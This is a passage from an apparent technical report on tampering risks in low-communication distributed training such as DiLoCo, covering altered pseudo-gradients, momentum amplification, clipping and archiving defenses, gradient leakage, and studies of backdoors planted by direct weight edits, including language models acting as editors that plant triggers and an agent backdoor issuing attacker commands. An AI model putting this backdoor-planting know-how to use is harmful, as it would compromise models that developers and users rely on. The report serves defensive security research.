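With a quorum of one, the shared update can come from a single site, in which case averaging does not dilute an altered message. Single-site updates were common when the Decoupled DiLoCo team mixed fast and slow hardware and switched off the extra waiting time. The average score on image tasks also fell to 25.7, from 37.6 when the syncer waited for all eight sites. Allowing a short wait raised it to 37.0. The developers chose the quorum for speed and reliability, but it also determines how much one corrupted message can affect the shared update.

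The syncer weights each site by the square of its reported token count divided by its reported step count. Doubling a site's reported token count would therefore quadruple its weight, raising its share among eight equal sites from 12.5% to 36%. The messages carrying these counts are tiny compared with the model fragments, but they need the same authentication.

For most of the model, the syncer also averages the lengths of the sites' updates separately from their directions. Honest updates are almost at right angles to one another, so a plain average of eight is much shorter than any one of them. Averaging the lengths separately preserves the usual length, and it would also weaken a crude attack. If one of eight updates were 100 times too long, a plain average would contain 12.5 ordinary update lengths of the attacker's direction. Separate averaging reduces this to about 4.7, but it also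 enlarges each honest update's direction to about 4.7, which would probably disrupt training. It does not reduce the effect of an altered update of ordinary length.

### How much of the change does honest training undo?

The total of 7δ assumes that later training does not counteract the alterations. In practice, every site starts its next round from the altered weights. If the alteration has raised the loss on ordinary data, local training will tend to reverse it, and the next pseudo-gradients will include that correction.

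A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose local training would remove a fixed share of the remaining error in each round, with no randomness. Applying the outer rule with DiLoCo's settings then gives the following errors in the weight, as multiples of δ:

| Share removed locally each round | At once | 3 rounds later | 5 rounds later | 11 rounds later | 20 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
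| None | 1.33 | 2.87 | 3.65 | 5.22 | 6.31 |
| 1% | 1.33 | 2.77 | 3.40 | 4.13 | 3.29 |
| 50% | 1.33 | −0.01 | −0.35 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

When local training strongly opposes the change, the error is almost gone after three rounds, then briefly overshoots in the other direction. When the opposition is weak, momentum keeps adding to the error for about eleven rounds before it starts to shrink.

The first row describes a flat direction, a change to the weights that doesn't affect the loss on the training data. Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients*, note that an error along such a direction neither grows nor decays. This probably helps defenders against untargeted tampering, because a change that damages the model on ordinary text also produces the gradients that repair it. But honest training does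 little to correct backdoors with rare triggers, like those Wang and colleagues used.

Sharma and colleagues worked out exactly when this kind of training is stable, meaning that errors outside the flat directions die out. They model the loss as a simple bowl with random variation between batches of data. The average error shrinks only if the outer learning rate, multiplied by the share of the error that local training removes, stays below 2(1 + μ)/(1 + 2μ), where μ is the momentum. With a momentum of 0.9, the limit is about 1.36. DiLoCo's outer learning rate of 0.7 keeps training well within this limit unless local training overshoots badly, removing more than 1.94 times the error.

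Even if the error shrinks on average, its mean square can grow without limit. Each round uses different data, so the correction varies from round to round, and it varies more when the error is large. Sharma and colleagues proved that raising the outer momentum can only reduce the amount of this noise that training can tolerate. Averaging over more workers helps because it divides the noise by the number of workers.

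They then tested the theory by training two copies of a model on identical data from slightly different starting weights. This is close to comparing a run that someone altered once with the same run left alone. On a small image classifier, the gap between the copies shrank at low momentum and grew at high momentum. In one setting, the gap grew with a single worker but shrank with two or more. Results for a larger image network and for language models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters mostly agreed with the theory.

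The analysis covers only plain gradient descent as the inner optimizer. DiLoCo uses AdamW, which carries running averages from round to round, so these limits are only a rough guide to a real run. They suggest that a run close to instability is easier to damage, since it could enlarge a small error by itself. That would help an attacker who wants general damage more than one who needs a precise change.

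Some DiLoCo configurations become unstable even without an attacker. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports runs with 1.5 billion parameters that continued training during communication, as Streaming DiLoCo does, but exchanged the whole model at once. One run diverged after about 900 steps. Another, which used Streaming DiLoCo's own learning rate and interval, diverged after about 500.

### Limits on the size of an update

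Developers usually clip the gradient norm at every step of an ordinary training run. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a training run published for outside auditing, used a clipping threshold of 1 and skipped five steps whenever the norm passed 5. Clipping affected only 0.16% of steps after warm-up, and only two batches in the entire run triggered the skipping rule, so a very large error in a per-step gradient would have stood out.

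Clipping limits the gradient as a whole, not each entry. In a gradient with a billion entries and a norm of 1, a typical entry is about 0.00003, so one entry could be thousands of times its usual size without exceeding the threshold. Clipping mainly restricts how many weights an error can push to Adam's ceiling at the same time.

The published DiLoCo algorithm has no equivalent limit on the outer update, but developers can add one. *EDiT* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2024) added one because bad training data caused sudden jumps in the loss. It discards a worker's pseudo-gradient if the norm is more than three standard deviations above that worker's recent average. It also gives larger updates less weight and then clips the combined update. If every worker looks abnormal, the model returns to the last shared weights. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on language models with up to 300 billion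 parameters, lists EDiT as part of its training strategy, so these checks are practical for large models.

The final clipping step would be the most useful defense against an attacker on the link. A worker calculates the norm of its own update before sending it, so the outlier test would miss an alteration made afterward. But each worker clips the combined update after receiving it, which also limits the effect of altering the aggregate. If the threshold were φ and the outer optimizer used DiLoCo's settings, one altered round could move the weights by at most 7φ in total.

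The weighting rule could even help an attacker, because it favors smaller updates. If two workers send updates with norms of 1 and 2, the smaller update gets 73% of the weight. This makes sense when large updates come from bad data, but an attacker could keep a malicious update small to give it more weight.

The clipping threshold should fall during training. Douillard and colleagues observed in 2023 that honest outer updates shrink as the inner learning rate falls, so a threshold fixed just above the early updates would later let an attacker send updates much larger than the honest ones. Stronger limits can hurt the model, though. In *AutoLoCo*, normalizing pseudo-gradients nearly halved the typical outer update during one phase of training but left the model with a higher final loss.

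### Tolerance of failures is not resistance to attack

The DiLoCo papers show that training works well even when some updates are missing. In the 2023 experiments, Douillard and colleagues randomly dropped half of the outer gradients to imitate reboots and lost packets. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by only 2.1% even when every worker had a different kind of data, although it spiked temporarily during training.

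*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulated the breakdowns of 1.2 million chips while training a model with 5 billion parameters. The system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for data-parallel training that could adjust to lost chips. The model's average score on text tasks was 69.8, the same as without failures. Rounding each number sent to four bits raised the loss by 0.09%, but rounding to two bits raised it by 32%.

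None of these tests included an attacker, so good results with half the messages missing are weak evidence of how training would go if a few messages were false. A failed site sends nothing, and the system can leave it out. Rounding errors are spread over the whole model and don't all push it in the same direction, so they partly cancel. An altered update arrives on time, looks valid, and can be directed entirely at one goal.

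Some related research includes attackers. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) combines Nesterov momentum with defenses against malicious participants. *SENTINEL* (2026) tested a defense for pipeline-parallel training among strangers, where attackers corrupted the activations and gradients passed between stages. The defense identified malicious behavior with an F1 score above 90%, a measure that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. But *SENTINEL* did not test DiLoCo's outer step. Developers have also begun to use low-communication methods among parties who do not trust one another. One example is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet and released in 2026.

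### Checking and keeping every message

The reduction in traffic makes an attacker's work easier, but it helps the defender more. Ordinary processors can easily authenticate 0.84 gigabits per second from end to end, and DiLoCo tolerates the delays and missing updates that an attacker on the link could still cause.

Developers could also keep a complete record of the updates. The 11 terabytes from the billion-parameter Streaming DiLoCo run would fit on one large hard drive. A link running continuously at 0.84 gigabits per second would carry about 900 terabytes in a hundred days, compared with 214,000 terabytes at 198 gigabits per second. If each site kept a hash of what it sent and the receiver kept the full message, any substitution would be easy to prove later.

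Decoupled DiLoCo can record an event tape, which lists when sites exchanged fragments, how many tokens each had processed and when machines failed. Replaying the tape reproduces the training run bit for bit. Google built this to study failures, but a developer who still had the data and a clean checkpoint could also use it to recompute a suspicious round and compare the result with the archived messages. Without tampering, the two should match exactly, so even a small change should be detectable.

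To repair the model, a developer has to restore the weights and either restore the momentum buffer from before the alteration or clear it. If the developer noticed the alteration right after it happened but restored only the weights, the buffer would still hold the error, and 5.67δ of the original 7δ would reach the weights over the following rounds. Sharma and colleagues mention work by Topollai and colleagues (2026) that restarts the outer momentum during training to keep it stable over a wider range of settings. Such restarts would also discard any part of an undetected error that had not yet reached the weights.

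## Can a backdoor be written into weights without poisoned data?

An attacker can write a backdoor into weights without poisoned data, at least in a finished model whose weights they can read in full. A backdoor is a property of the weights, so an attacker can use any method that finds suitable weights, including but not limited to training on poisoned examples. Subtracting the clean weights from the backdoored ones gives a vector called a delta, and adding the delta to the clean model produces the backdoored one. An altered pseudo-gradient also adds a delta to the shared model, so in principle it could plant a backdoor even if every document in the developer's training data is clean.

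### Why a small change can be enough

A backdoor needs a detector for the trigger, which can sometimes be a single neuron, and a connection from that detector to the output. Suppose a neuron computes a score from its inputs and outputs that score if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. Ordinary inputs score between −4 and −1, so the neuron outputs 0 and adds nothing to any answer's total. The trigger raises the score to 3. If the connection to a wrong answer has a weight of 4, the trigger adds 12 to that answer's total, enough to overtake a right answer that was ahead by 5.

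Trained networks usually have enough spare capacity for an attacker to write a backdoor directly into the weights. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) found that about 90% of the filters in an image network could each be disabled, one at a time, with less than a 5% drop in accuracy. Some neurons also respond to seemingly arbitrary patterns that the rest of the network largely ignores. Hong and colleagues showed that a single neuron can compute "and", "or" or "not", so an attacker with enough spare neurons could in theory build any logical rule.

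### Training the delta or calculating it

An attacker can create a malicious update by training a private copy of the model on backdoor examples and subtracting the original weights from the new ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' model replacement works this way. These examples never leave the attacker's computer, so the developer could inspect the whole training corpus and find nothing wrong.

An attacker can also work out the new weights directly, by hand or with a formula. This may still require a few examples to measure how the model responds to the trigger, but they don't enter the developer's corpus either. Defenses that filter training data, or limit the influence of poisoned examples during training, therefore miss both kinds of weight change.

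Training on poisoned data and editing weights directly can produce very different deltas with the same effect. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, used both methods to plant a backdoor in a news classifier built on a 494-million-parameter language model. Training on poisoned articles changed 99.84% of the parameters, while a direct edit changed 0.02%. Both reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, and the directly edited model was slightly more accurate on ordinary articles. Updates from honest sites also change nearly every weight, so a trained delta wouldn't look unusual just for changing so many. A sparse delta would mainly help an attacker who can reach only part of the model.

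### From handcrafted neurons to edited memories

Hong and colleagues were among the first to plant backdoors by changing weights directly. They took trained image classifiers, found neurons the network could do without, and changed their weights so that the trigger produced a label of the attacker's choice. On four datasets, including handwritten digits and celebrity faces, the attack success rate was at least 96%, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points. The attack took between a few minutes and an hour and needed only 50 to 250 sample images. The poisoning attack they used for comparison altered 5% to 20% of the training data.

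The attacker had the complete network and, for the harder targets, adjusted the trigger to suit it. Hong and colleagues also excluded some combinations of network and trigger because the trigger was unsuitable or because neither their method nor poisoning worked. The 96% therefore applies only to the combinations that worked and doesn't measure the chance of success with an arbitrary trigger.

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) brought direct editing to language models by adapting a technique for correcting facts. Researchers who edit facts often treat some layers of a language model as a memory of key-value pairs. The key might be the model's internal representation of "the CEO of Apple", and the value a representation that leads it to answer "Tim Cook". To edit the fact, researchers look for a small change to one layer's weights that gives this key a new value and leaves the values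 of other keys almost unchanged.

In BadEdit, the trigger serves as the key and the attacker's chosen output as the value. One key is often enough to edit a fact, but a trigger has to work in any sentence, and its internal representation changes with the surrounding words. Li and colleagues therefore used several key-value pairs taken from different examples. They also included the same examples without the trigger to preserve the model's normal answers.

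BadEdit was tested on GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. With 15 poisoned examples, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% for labeling the sentiment of film reviews and about 96% for making open-ended replies negative. Editing GPT-2 XL took two minutes. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of examples gave an ASR of 74% and lowered the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test by a quarter. Fine-tuning on the full dataset of 67,349 reviews raised the ASR to 99% but lowered the question-answering score even more. BadEdit barely changed that score.

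Some of the evidence that BadEdit leaves a model's abilities intact is weak. Without examples in its prompt, the clean GPT-2 XL labeled only 57.8% of reviews correctly, and guessing would get about half right, so the score had little room to fall. The result with examples in the prompt is more convincing, because accuracy stayed at 86%.

### Larger models that run commands

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) reports backdoors in language models of 8 to 31 billion parameters that work as agents, using tools and running commands on a computer. The method repurposes dormant neurons, those whose removal hardly changes the model's predictions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came up with the central idea in February 2026.

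Editing seven neurons in the 8-billion-parameter model made it issue the attacker's chosen command in 98.8% of triggered test cases and none of the ordinary ones. This is the strongest evidence that direct editing can do more than change a label, because the model had to write several words in the right order and in a format the surrounding software would execute.

Zeng and colleagues' results are lower for Qwen3.6-27B than for the other larger models, although they describe the larger models as equally vulnerable. The attack success rate was 51% with 23 examples of agents at work and 84% with 2,393. In a test with a kind of agent software that the researchers had not used when making the edit, the model produced exactly the intended action 40% of the time.

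The edits also left traces in the weights. A detector built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of edited models without a clean copy for comparison, but it also flagged 9.7% of clean ones. In a public library of 1,000 models, ten of them with backdoors, the detector would flag about nine of the ten and 96 clean models. That many false alarms would be a burden for a large library, but a developer checking a single model could reasonably investigate one.

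### Asking a language model to make the edit

The editing methods described so far depend on a procedure worked out in advance. In early November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that general-purpose language models could read and rewrite the weights of other networks without such a procedure. They called this weight-space programming. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) summarizes their best-known result, in which an edit to 0.016% of a small language model's weights raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Two studies later that month examined whether language models could plant backdoors in the same way.

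Wang, Lu and Li gave five language models, which they call editors, a target network's weights and a plain-language description of the backdoor they wanted. The editors could not see examples of the task, run the target, or compute gradients. The three targets were a small network that reads handwritten digits, a larger one that classifies photographs, and the news classifier. The table gives the ASR for each target and the photograph classifier's accuracy on ordinary images, which was 92.0% before editing.

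| Editor | Digits, ASR | Photographs, ASR | News, ASR | Photographs, ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 0.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% | 100% | 0.9% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 3.5% | 69.5% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 91.6% |

GPT-6 Astra changed only six of the digit network's roughly 235,000 parameters, and accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same. Every editor planted a backdoor in that network, but only Astra did so in the language model. Changing fewer weights did not always mean less damage. DeepSeek changed the fewest weights of the four editors that succeeded on photographs, yet its edited network assigned the attacker's label to 24% of ordinary images from other classes.

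The 100% attack success rate covers only the models that the editors returned. It is not the probability that a request will succeed, because Wang, Lu and Li did not have complete records of every attempt. The language model also only had to choose among four news categories, and the trigger always came at the end of the article.

In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated their experiment more often and gave the editing model more help. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash edited three open models, with 0.8, 1 and 3 billion parameters, so that a trigger would make each one label positive reviews as negative. The editing model received a few hundred labeled reviews and could run the target a limited number of times, but it had no access to gradients and no instructions about which weights to change.

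Over 18 sessions, the attack success rate averaged 99.2% on the kind of review used for editing and 97.6% on another kind. A session took about 16 minutes and cost $1.74 on average. The smallest edit changed 6,144 of 1.24 billion parameters.

The editor's first attempts were much less precise, raising the error rate on strings resembling the trigger by as much as 25 to 55 percentage points. It took several revisions to bring the increase below 4 points. Edits made with short business reviews still misfired more often on longer film reviews, where the error rate on similar strings rose by about 9 to 10 points.

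The edits hardly changed scores on common benchmarks. The average score on seven multiple-choice tests moved by less than 0.1 point, and scores for mathematics and following instructions fell by less than 2 points on average. Overall accuracy can hide an edit because new errors on positive reviews may cancel out improvements on negative ones. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that developers report errors separately for each class and test with a wide range of text.

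DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash almost completely failed on a language model in Wang, Lu and Li's study, but succeeded in all 18 of Liu and colleagues' sessions. The targets and triggers differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The most likely explanation is that the editor in the second study could run the model, see what went wrong and try again. An attacker who can only alter messages on a link might not have that opportunity.

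### Evidence that editing is less reliable

Results on harmless edits are less impressive. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested five language models on 42 tasks that involved reading, repairing or writing weights. The best models could write a working game-playing network from scratch, but none came close to matching gradient-based repair when the target was a language model. Average scores on repair tasks ranged from 0.19 to 0.57 out of 1. The models were also no better than chance, and sometimes worse, at telling impossible edits from difficult ones.

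These scores are lower bounds because the benchmark gave zero to any run its automatic checks flagged, and nobody had yet reviewed those runs. Marasini and colleagues also did not test GPT-6 Astra, the only editor that planted a backdoor in a language model without running that model.

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, used Astra to try to improve two language models, with 0.8 billion and 9 billion parameters, on tests of mathematics, science and other skills. In 6 of 16 searches, Astra kept the original weights because it couldn't confirm that any edit helped. Three searches to raise the smaller model's mathematics score produced gains of 29, 5 and 27 points.

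No edit to the larger model raised its score by more than about 3 points on questions held back for the final test. One edit raised the mathematics score by 30 points on the questions used during editing but slightly lowered it on the held-back ones. These results don't prove that larger models are harder to edit, since the 9-billion-parameter model already answered 97.7% of the held-back mathematics questions correctly.

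Planting a backdoor may be easier than improving a model, because a backdoor only has to push the output one way when a particular feature is present, while an improvement has to help on many different questions. That would explain why the same editors can do well at planting backdoors and badly at improving models. But it also suggests that the high success rates apply to narrow backdoors, such as one that switches a label, and not to arbitrary new behavior.

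It is also unclear whether the editors understand the weights or find good edits through trial and error. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns that an edit that improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding. The improvement would still be real, but an attacker who relied on search would need a copy of the model to experiment on.

### Backdoors that nobody can find by inspection

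Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues' NP-hardness proof shows that some backdoors must be hard to find, but it doesn't give a way to make one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives explicit methods. In its example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a loan-approval model. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few digits, without the bank ever finding out.

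Their first method works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only someone with the secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats part of each application as a signature on the rest and changes the decision if the signature is valid. Without the key, finding even one application on which the original and altered models disagree would amount to forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

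This protects the backdoor from a bank with black-box access, which can only submit applications and see the decisions. A bank that can read the weights might notice the signature checker, which *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes as easy to discover this way.

Goldwasser and colleagues' second method meets a stricter standard called white-box undetectability. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that under this standard, no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one, even with access to all its weights and training data. The method applies to networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output layer. The company follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Detecting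 the pattern would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are intractable, such as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

Large language models don't meet these conditions, since training changes all their layers. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They did prove that any network can be rewritten so that gradient descent no longer changes it, but developers would soon notice a model that stopped learning during pretraining.

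Two 2026 papers extend the theory to deeper networks. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) constructed backdoors that no one could reliably detect from the weights, even with unlimited computing power. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical. The construction again requires the first layer to be random and fixed. They also point out that, with the earlier lattice-based method, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the backdoor does.

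Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) came closer to practical systems in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* by starting with trained image classifiers. Their method adds a faint pattern to some of the weights and hides it with random noise. They proved that distinguishing the backdoored model from a clean model with the same kind of noise is at least as hard as a statistical problem believed to be intractable. On a standard set of photographs, the attack success rate was above 93%, though accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points. A developer with the original weights could still see that the model had been changed.

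The known way to make a backdoor in a language model white-box undetectable uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical. No one has yet proved that an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in an ordinary language model during pretraining.

These proofs also limit only what a defender can learn from examining the model, not from how the weights were produced. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest requiring the company to prove that it carried out the training correctly, including its choice of random numbers, and Hong and colleagues make a similar proposal. Proofs of correct training take a lot of computation, but developers who run their own sites can get much of the benefit by authenticating and archiving the updates.

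### Editing a model that is still learning

The experiments on direct editing all used finished models, most of them small, and most of the tasks were classification. The attacker could read every weight. In a multi-site pretraining run, the weights keep changing, so a delta calculated for one version of the model might be applied to a later one. By then, a neuron that was dormant when the attacker calculated the delta could be in use.

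The model may also lack the abilities that these edits exploit. An edit that makes a model mislabel reviews redirects its existing ability to label them. Early in pretraining, the model might not have that ability, and even a well-chosen edit would then have nothing to redirect.

The training software could also change the strength of the edit. DiLoCo's outer optimizer can enlarge an added delta up to sevenfold over the following rounds. Liu and colleagues' editor had to adjust its changes repeatedly to keep them from affecting inputs without the trigger, so an edit that kept growing might start to affect those inputs. In ordinary data-parallel training, Adam's rescaling would distort the delta immediately.

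## What would an attacker on the link need to know?

To plant a particular backdoor, an attacker on the link would probably need a recent copy of the model's weights and a way to match the numbers in a message to the model's parameters. All the direct edits to language models described so far relied on both. Damaging a model takes much less knowledge. How much an attacker could learn by listening to unencrypted traffic depends on the training method.

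### What unencrypted traffic reveals

The attacker first needs to know the architecture, meaning the number of layers, their widths and how they connect. Training messages don't contain a description of it, but their sizes give hints. Developers often publish the architecture anyway.

The attacker also has to match each number in a message to a parameter. A mistake of one position would put every altered value on the wrong weight. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a system that packs whole tensors, the model's blocks of weights, into 24 fragments. The software sorts the tensors by size and puts each one into whichever fragment is smallest so far. Anyone who knows the architecture and this rule could work out what each fragment contains, so a developer shouldn't count on the packing to hide anything.

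Current weights are harder to get from gradients. With a step size of 0.1, a gradient of 3 lowers a parameter by 0.3, but it doesn't show whether the parameter went from 10 to 9.7 or from 2 to 1.7. An attacker who knew the random starting weights and the optimizer could replay the whole run if they had recorded every gradient from the first step, but not if they began listening halfway through.

The optimizer's settings do not normally cross the link either, but its running averages of past gradients are easier to reconstruct. With the common AdamW decay rates of 0.9 and 0.95, gradients more than 100 steps old make up less than 1% of either average. A listener who knew the settings could therefore estimate both averages from about 100 complete gradients.

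Decoupled DiLoCo is different because its sites send fragments of the weights themselves to the syncer. Each of the 24 fragments is sent once every 24 steps, so at one step per second a listener would see the entire model in under half a minute. But this depends on which link the attacker can read. The syncer is divided into parts, one for each site, which combine pseudo-gradients among themselves. If each part sits beside its site, the long-distance link normally carries only pseudo-gradients.

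Even then, the full weights sometimes cross the link. When a site rejoins after a long failure, another site sends it a copy of the model and the inner optimizer's state. Ordinary data-parallel training has the same weakness if it can add machines during a run, because each new copy of the model needs the current weights and the optimizer's averages, which together are three times the size of the model.

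| Method and link | Current weights | Optimizer and clipping rules | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | Not from gradients, but exposed when a new copy joins | Not sent | Visible at every step |
| DiLoCo | Not from pseudo-gradients | Not sent | Visible at every round |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, site to syncer | Yes, within 24 steps | Partly, by comparing fragments sent and returned | Yes, messages include step counts |
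| Decoupled DiLoCo, between parts of the syncer | Only when a site receives a full copy | Not sent | Visible at every exchange |
| Pipeline-parallel | No, only activations and their gradients | Not sent | Visible for every batch |

Encryption would hide the contents of all these messages, though probably not when the sites exchange them or roughly how large they are.

### Gradients can reveal training data

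Gradients also contain information about the examples that produced them. In a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant, the gradient for the weights is the input times an error, and the gradient for the constant is the error. If the input is (3, 5) and the error is 0.2, the gradients are (0.6, 1.0) and 0.2. Dividing the first by the second recovers the input, (3, 5).

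*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) extended this idea to deep networks. The attacker knows the model's architecture and current weights and has intercepted a gradient. The attacker starts with a random guess at the training example, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the guess until the two gradients match. This method recovered photographs almost exactly. With the language model BERT, it turned meaningless strings into nearly complete sentences within 30 rounds.

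Averaging gradients over several inputs makes the inputs harder to recover. Suppose the simple model is also trained on the input (1, −1), with an error of 0.4. The summed gradients are (1.0, 0.6) and 0.6, and dividing the first by the second gives about (1.7, 1), which matches neither input. Zhu, Liu and Han found that recovering larger batches took more rounds.

Later attacks on language models exploit the fact that each token in a batch adds at most one direction to a layer's gradient. If the batch has fewer tokens than the layer has dimensions, these directions fill only part of the space, so an attacker can test whether a guessed word fits. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) made this approach work better with noisy gradients and tested it on batches of up to 16 sequences. But a layer typically has thousands of dimensions, while a pretraining batch often has millions of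 tokens, so almost any word would fit.

In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) got further by also generating candidate sentences and searching for a set whose gradients add up to the observed one. On batches of 16 long film reviews, their reconstructions scored 76 out of 100 for overlap with the original text, compared with 32 for an earlier method. They still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128. They cut each review to at most 512 tokens, so even the largest batch had no more than about 65,000 tokens.

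Many local steps did not prevent leakage in Li and Li's test. With GPT-2 and a small set of film reviews, the score was 99 after two passes over the local data and 96 after 20. That result is probably weak evidence about DiLoCo, whose sites normally see new text at every step. Li and Li trained the model repeatedly on the same reviews, so an attacker had far fewer examples to recover from the update.

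An attacker who sees only the aggregate may still recover some training text. *MineGrad* (2026) recovers 16-token sentences from the combined gradients of two users fine-tuning a small set of added weights. This makes leakage a more realistic concern when several organizations fine-tune a model on private records than when one company pretrains on trillions of tokens.

An attacker needs the model's weights to exploit leakage, so leakage does not solve the tampering attacker's main problem. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes the adversary usually assumed as one who can intercept the traffic and fully knows the architecture and parameters. Some attacks need more. According to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025), one earlier method depended heavily on knowing the exact length of each training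 sequence.

An attacker who already has the weights could use text recovered from gradients to make a backdoor less conspicuous. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, the dishonest server did much less damage to ordinary answers when it trained its backdoor with such text. The model in that case was being fine-tuned on private medical data, but much pretraining text comes from the public web, where an attacker could collect similar text without intercepting gradients.

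### Altering numbers without reading them

The closest evidence on tampering with unreadable values comes from secure multiparty computation (MPC), which lets several servers train a model on data that none of them can see. The servers split every number into shares that add up to it. If one server holds 12 and another holds −5, the secret number is 7. Neither server can work out the secret alone, but if the first changes its share to 15, the secret becomes 10.

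Some MPC protocols catch this change, but many are "passively secure", which means they protect against servers that try to learn secrets but otherwise follow the rules. In nearly all of these protocols, a cheating server can add an error of its choice when the servers multiply two secret numbers. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Escudero and colleagues, 2025) studied what such a server could do to a model during training. The server knew the training procedure but could not read the weights or the training data.

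The first method was to train a separate model on the attacker's own data, calculate a malicious gradient for that model, and add it to the secret gradient. This worked on logistic regression, a simple model with one layer of weights. Two such models trained on similar data end up with similar weights, so a gradient made for one also works on the other.

It didn't work on neural networks, because very different weights can produce the same behavior. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of 1,000 neurons therefore has an enormous number of equivalent arrangements, and a gradient made for one arrangement would change the wrong neurons in another.

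For neural networks, Jagielski and colleagues instead overwrote a single neuron, whatever it had been doing before, so that it responded to the trigger and strongly favored the attacker's chosen answer. They adapted this from the handcrafted backdoors of Hong and colleagues, who could read the weights. The backdoor results for both kinds of model were:

| Training data | Logistic regression, ASR | Logistic regression, accuracy before and after | Two-layer network, ASR | Two-layer network, accuracy before and after |
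|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing pictures | 99.96% | 84%, 83% | 90% | 86%, 86% |
| Hospital records | 100% | 61%, 61% | 100% | 58%, 57% |
| Shopping records | 100% | 70%, 70% | 100% | 55%, 51% |

The same weakness enabled attacks on privacy and fairness. By exaggerating one example's effect on training, a server could make it much easier to tell whether that example was in the training data. A more extreme version copied a training picture into the weights almost perfectly, but left the model no better than guessing. In a fairness test on census records from five US states, the attack lowered a neural network's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points for California and 2.7 points for the other states.

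These results show that secrecy alone does not protect a model from a planted backdoor, but they are weaker evidence about language models. The first layer of a two-layer network receives the input directly, so the attacker knows what the trigger looks like there. A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers learned during training, and each later layer works on the previous layer's output. An attacker who can't read the weights doesn't know what the trigger looks like in that list or in any later layer.

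Jagielski and colleagues also ran their experiments in a simulator, where the server could identify exactly which calculation it was altering. An attacker looking at an encrypted stream might not know where one tensor ends and the next begins.

Encryption without authentication can have a similar weakness. With some ciphers, flipping a bit in the encrypted message flips the same bit in the decrypted one. The attacker has less control than when adding a chosen error, because the effect of a flip depends on the hidden number. With message authentication, which MACsec includes, the receiver would reject the altered message.

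Checking even a small random sample could expose widespread tampering. The backdoor in the clothing classifier required about 1.5 million altered multiplications. If the servers could check one multiplication in 50,000, they would almost certainly catch at least one error. Jagielski and colleagues did not know how to build such a check efficiently into MPC, and they expected an attacker could plant a backdoor with far fewer errors. Sites that keep records of their messages could compare random samples much more easily.

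### When the model has moved on

An attacker who has copied the weights still needs time to prepare a delta, and honest training continues in the meantime. Li and colleagues took two minutes to edit GPT-2 XL with BadEdit, and Liu and colleagues' automated sessions took about 16 minutes. At one step per second, a model would take 120 steps in two minutes and about 960 in 16.

The neuron in the earlier example produced scores between −4 and −1 on ordinary inputs and 3 on the trigger, and it affected the answer only when its score was positive. If honest training lowered all its scores by 3.5 before the delta arrived, the trigger would score −0.5 and the backdoor would do nothing. If training raised the scores by 2 instead, some ordinary inputs would score as high as 1. On those inputs, the neuron would add as much as 4 to the wrong answer's total, enough to change close decisions.

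At the AdamW learning rate of 0.0003 used earlier, a weight could move by about 0.007 in 24 steps and about 0.29 in 960. Actual movements are usually much smaller because successive steps partly cancel. They also shrink as the learning rate falls, so a delta should stay usable for longer near the end of training.

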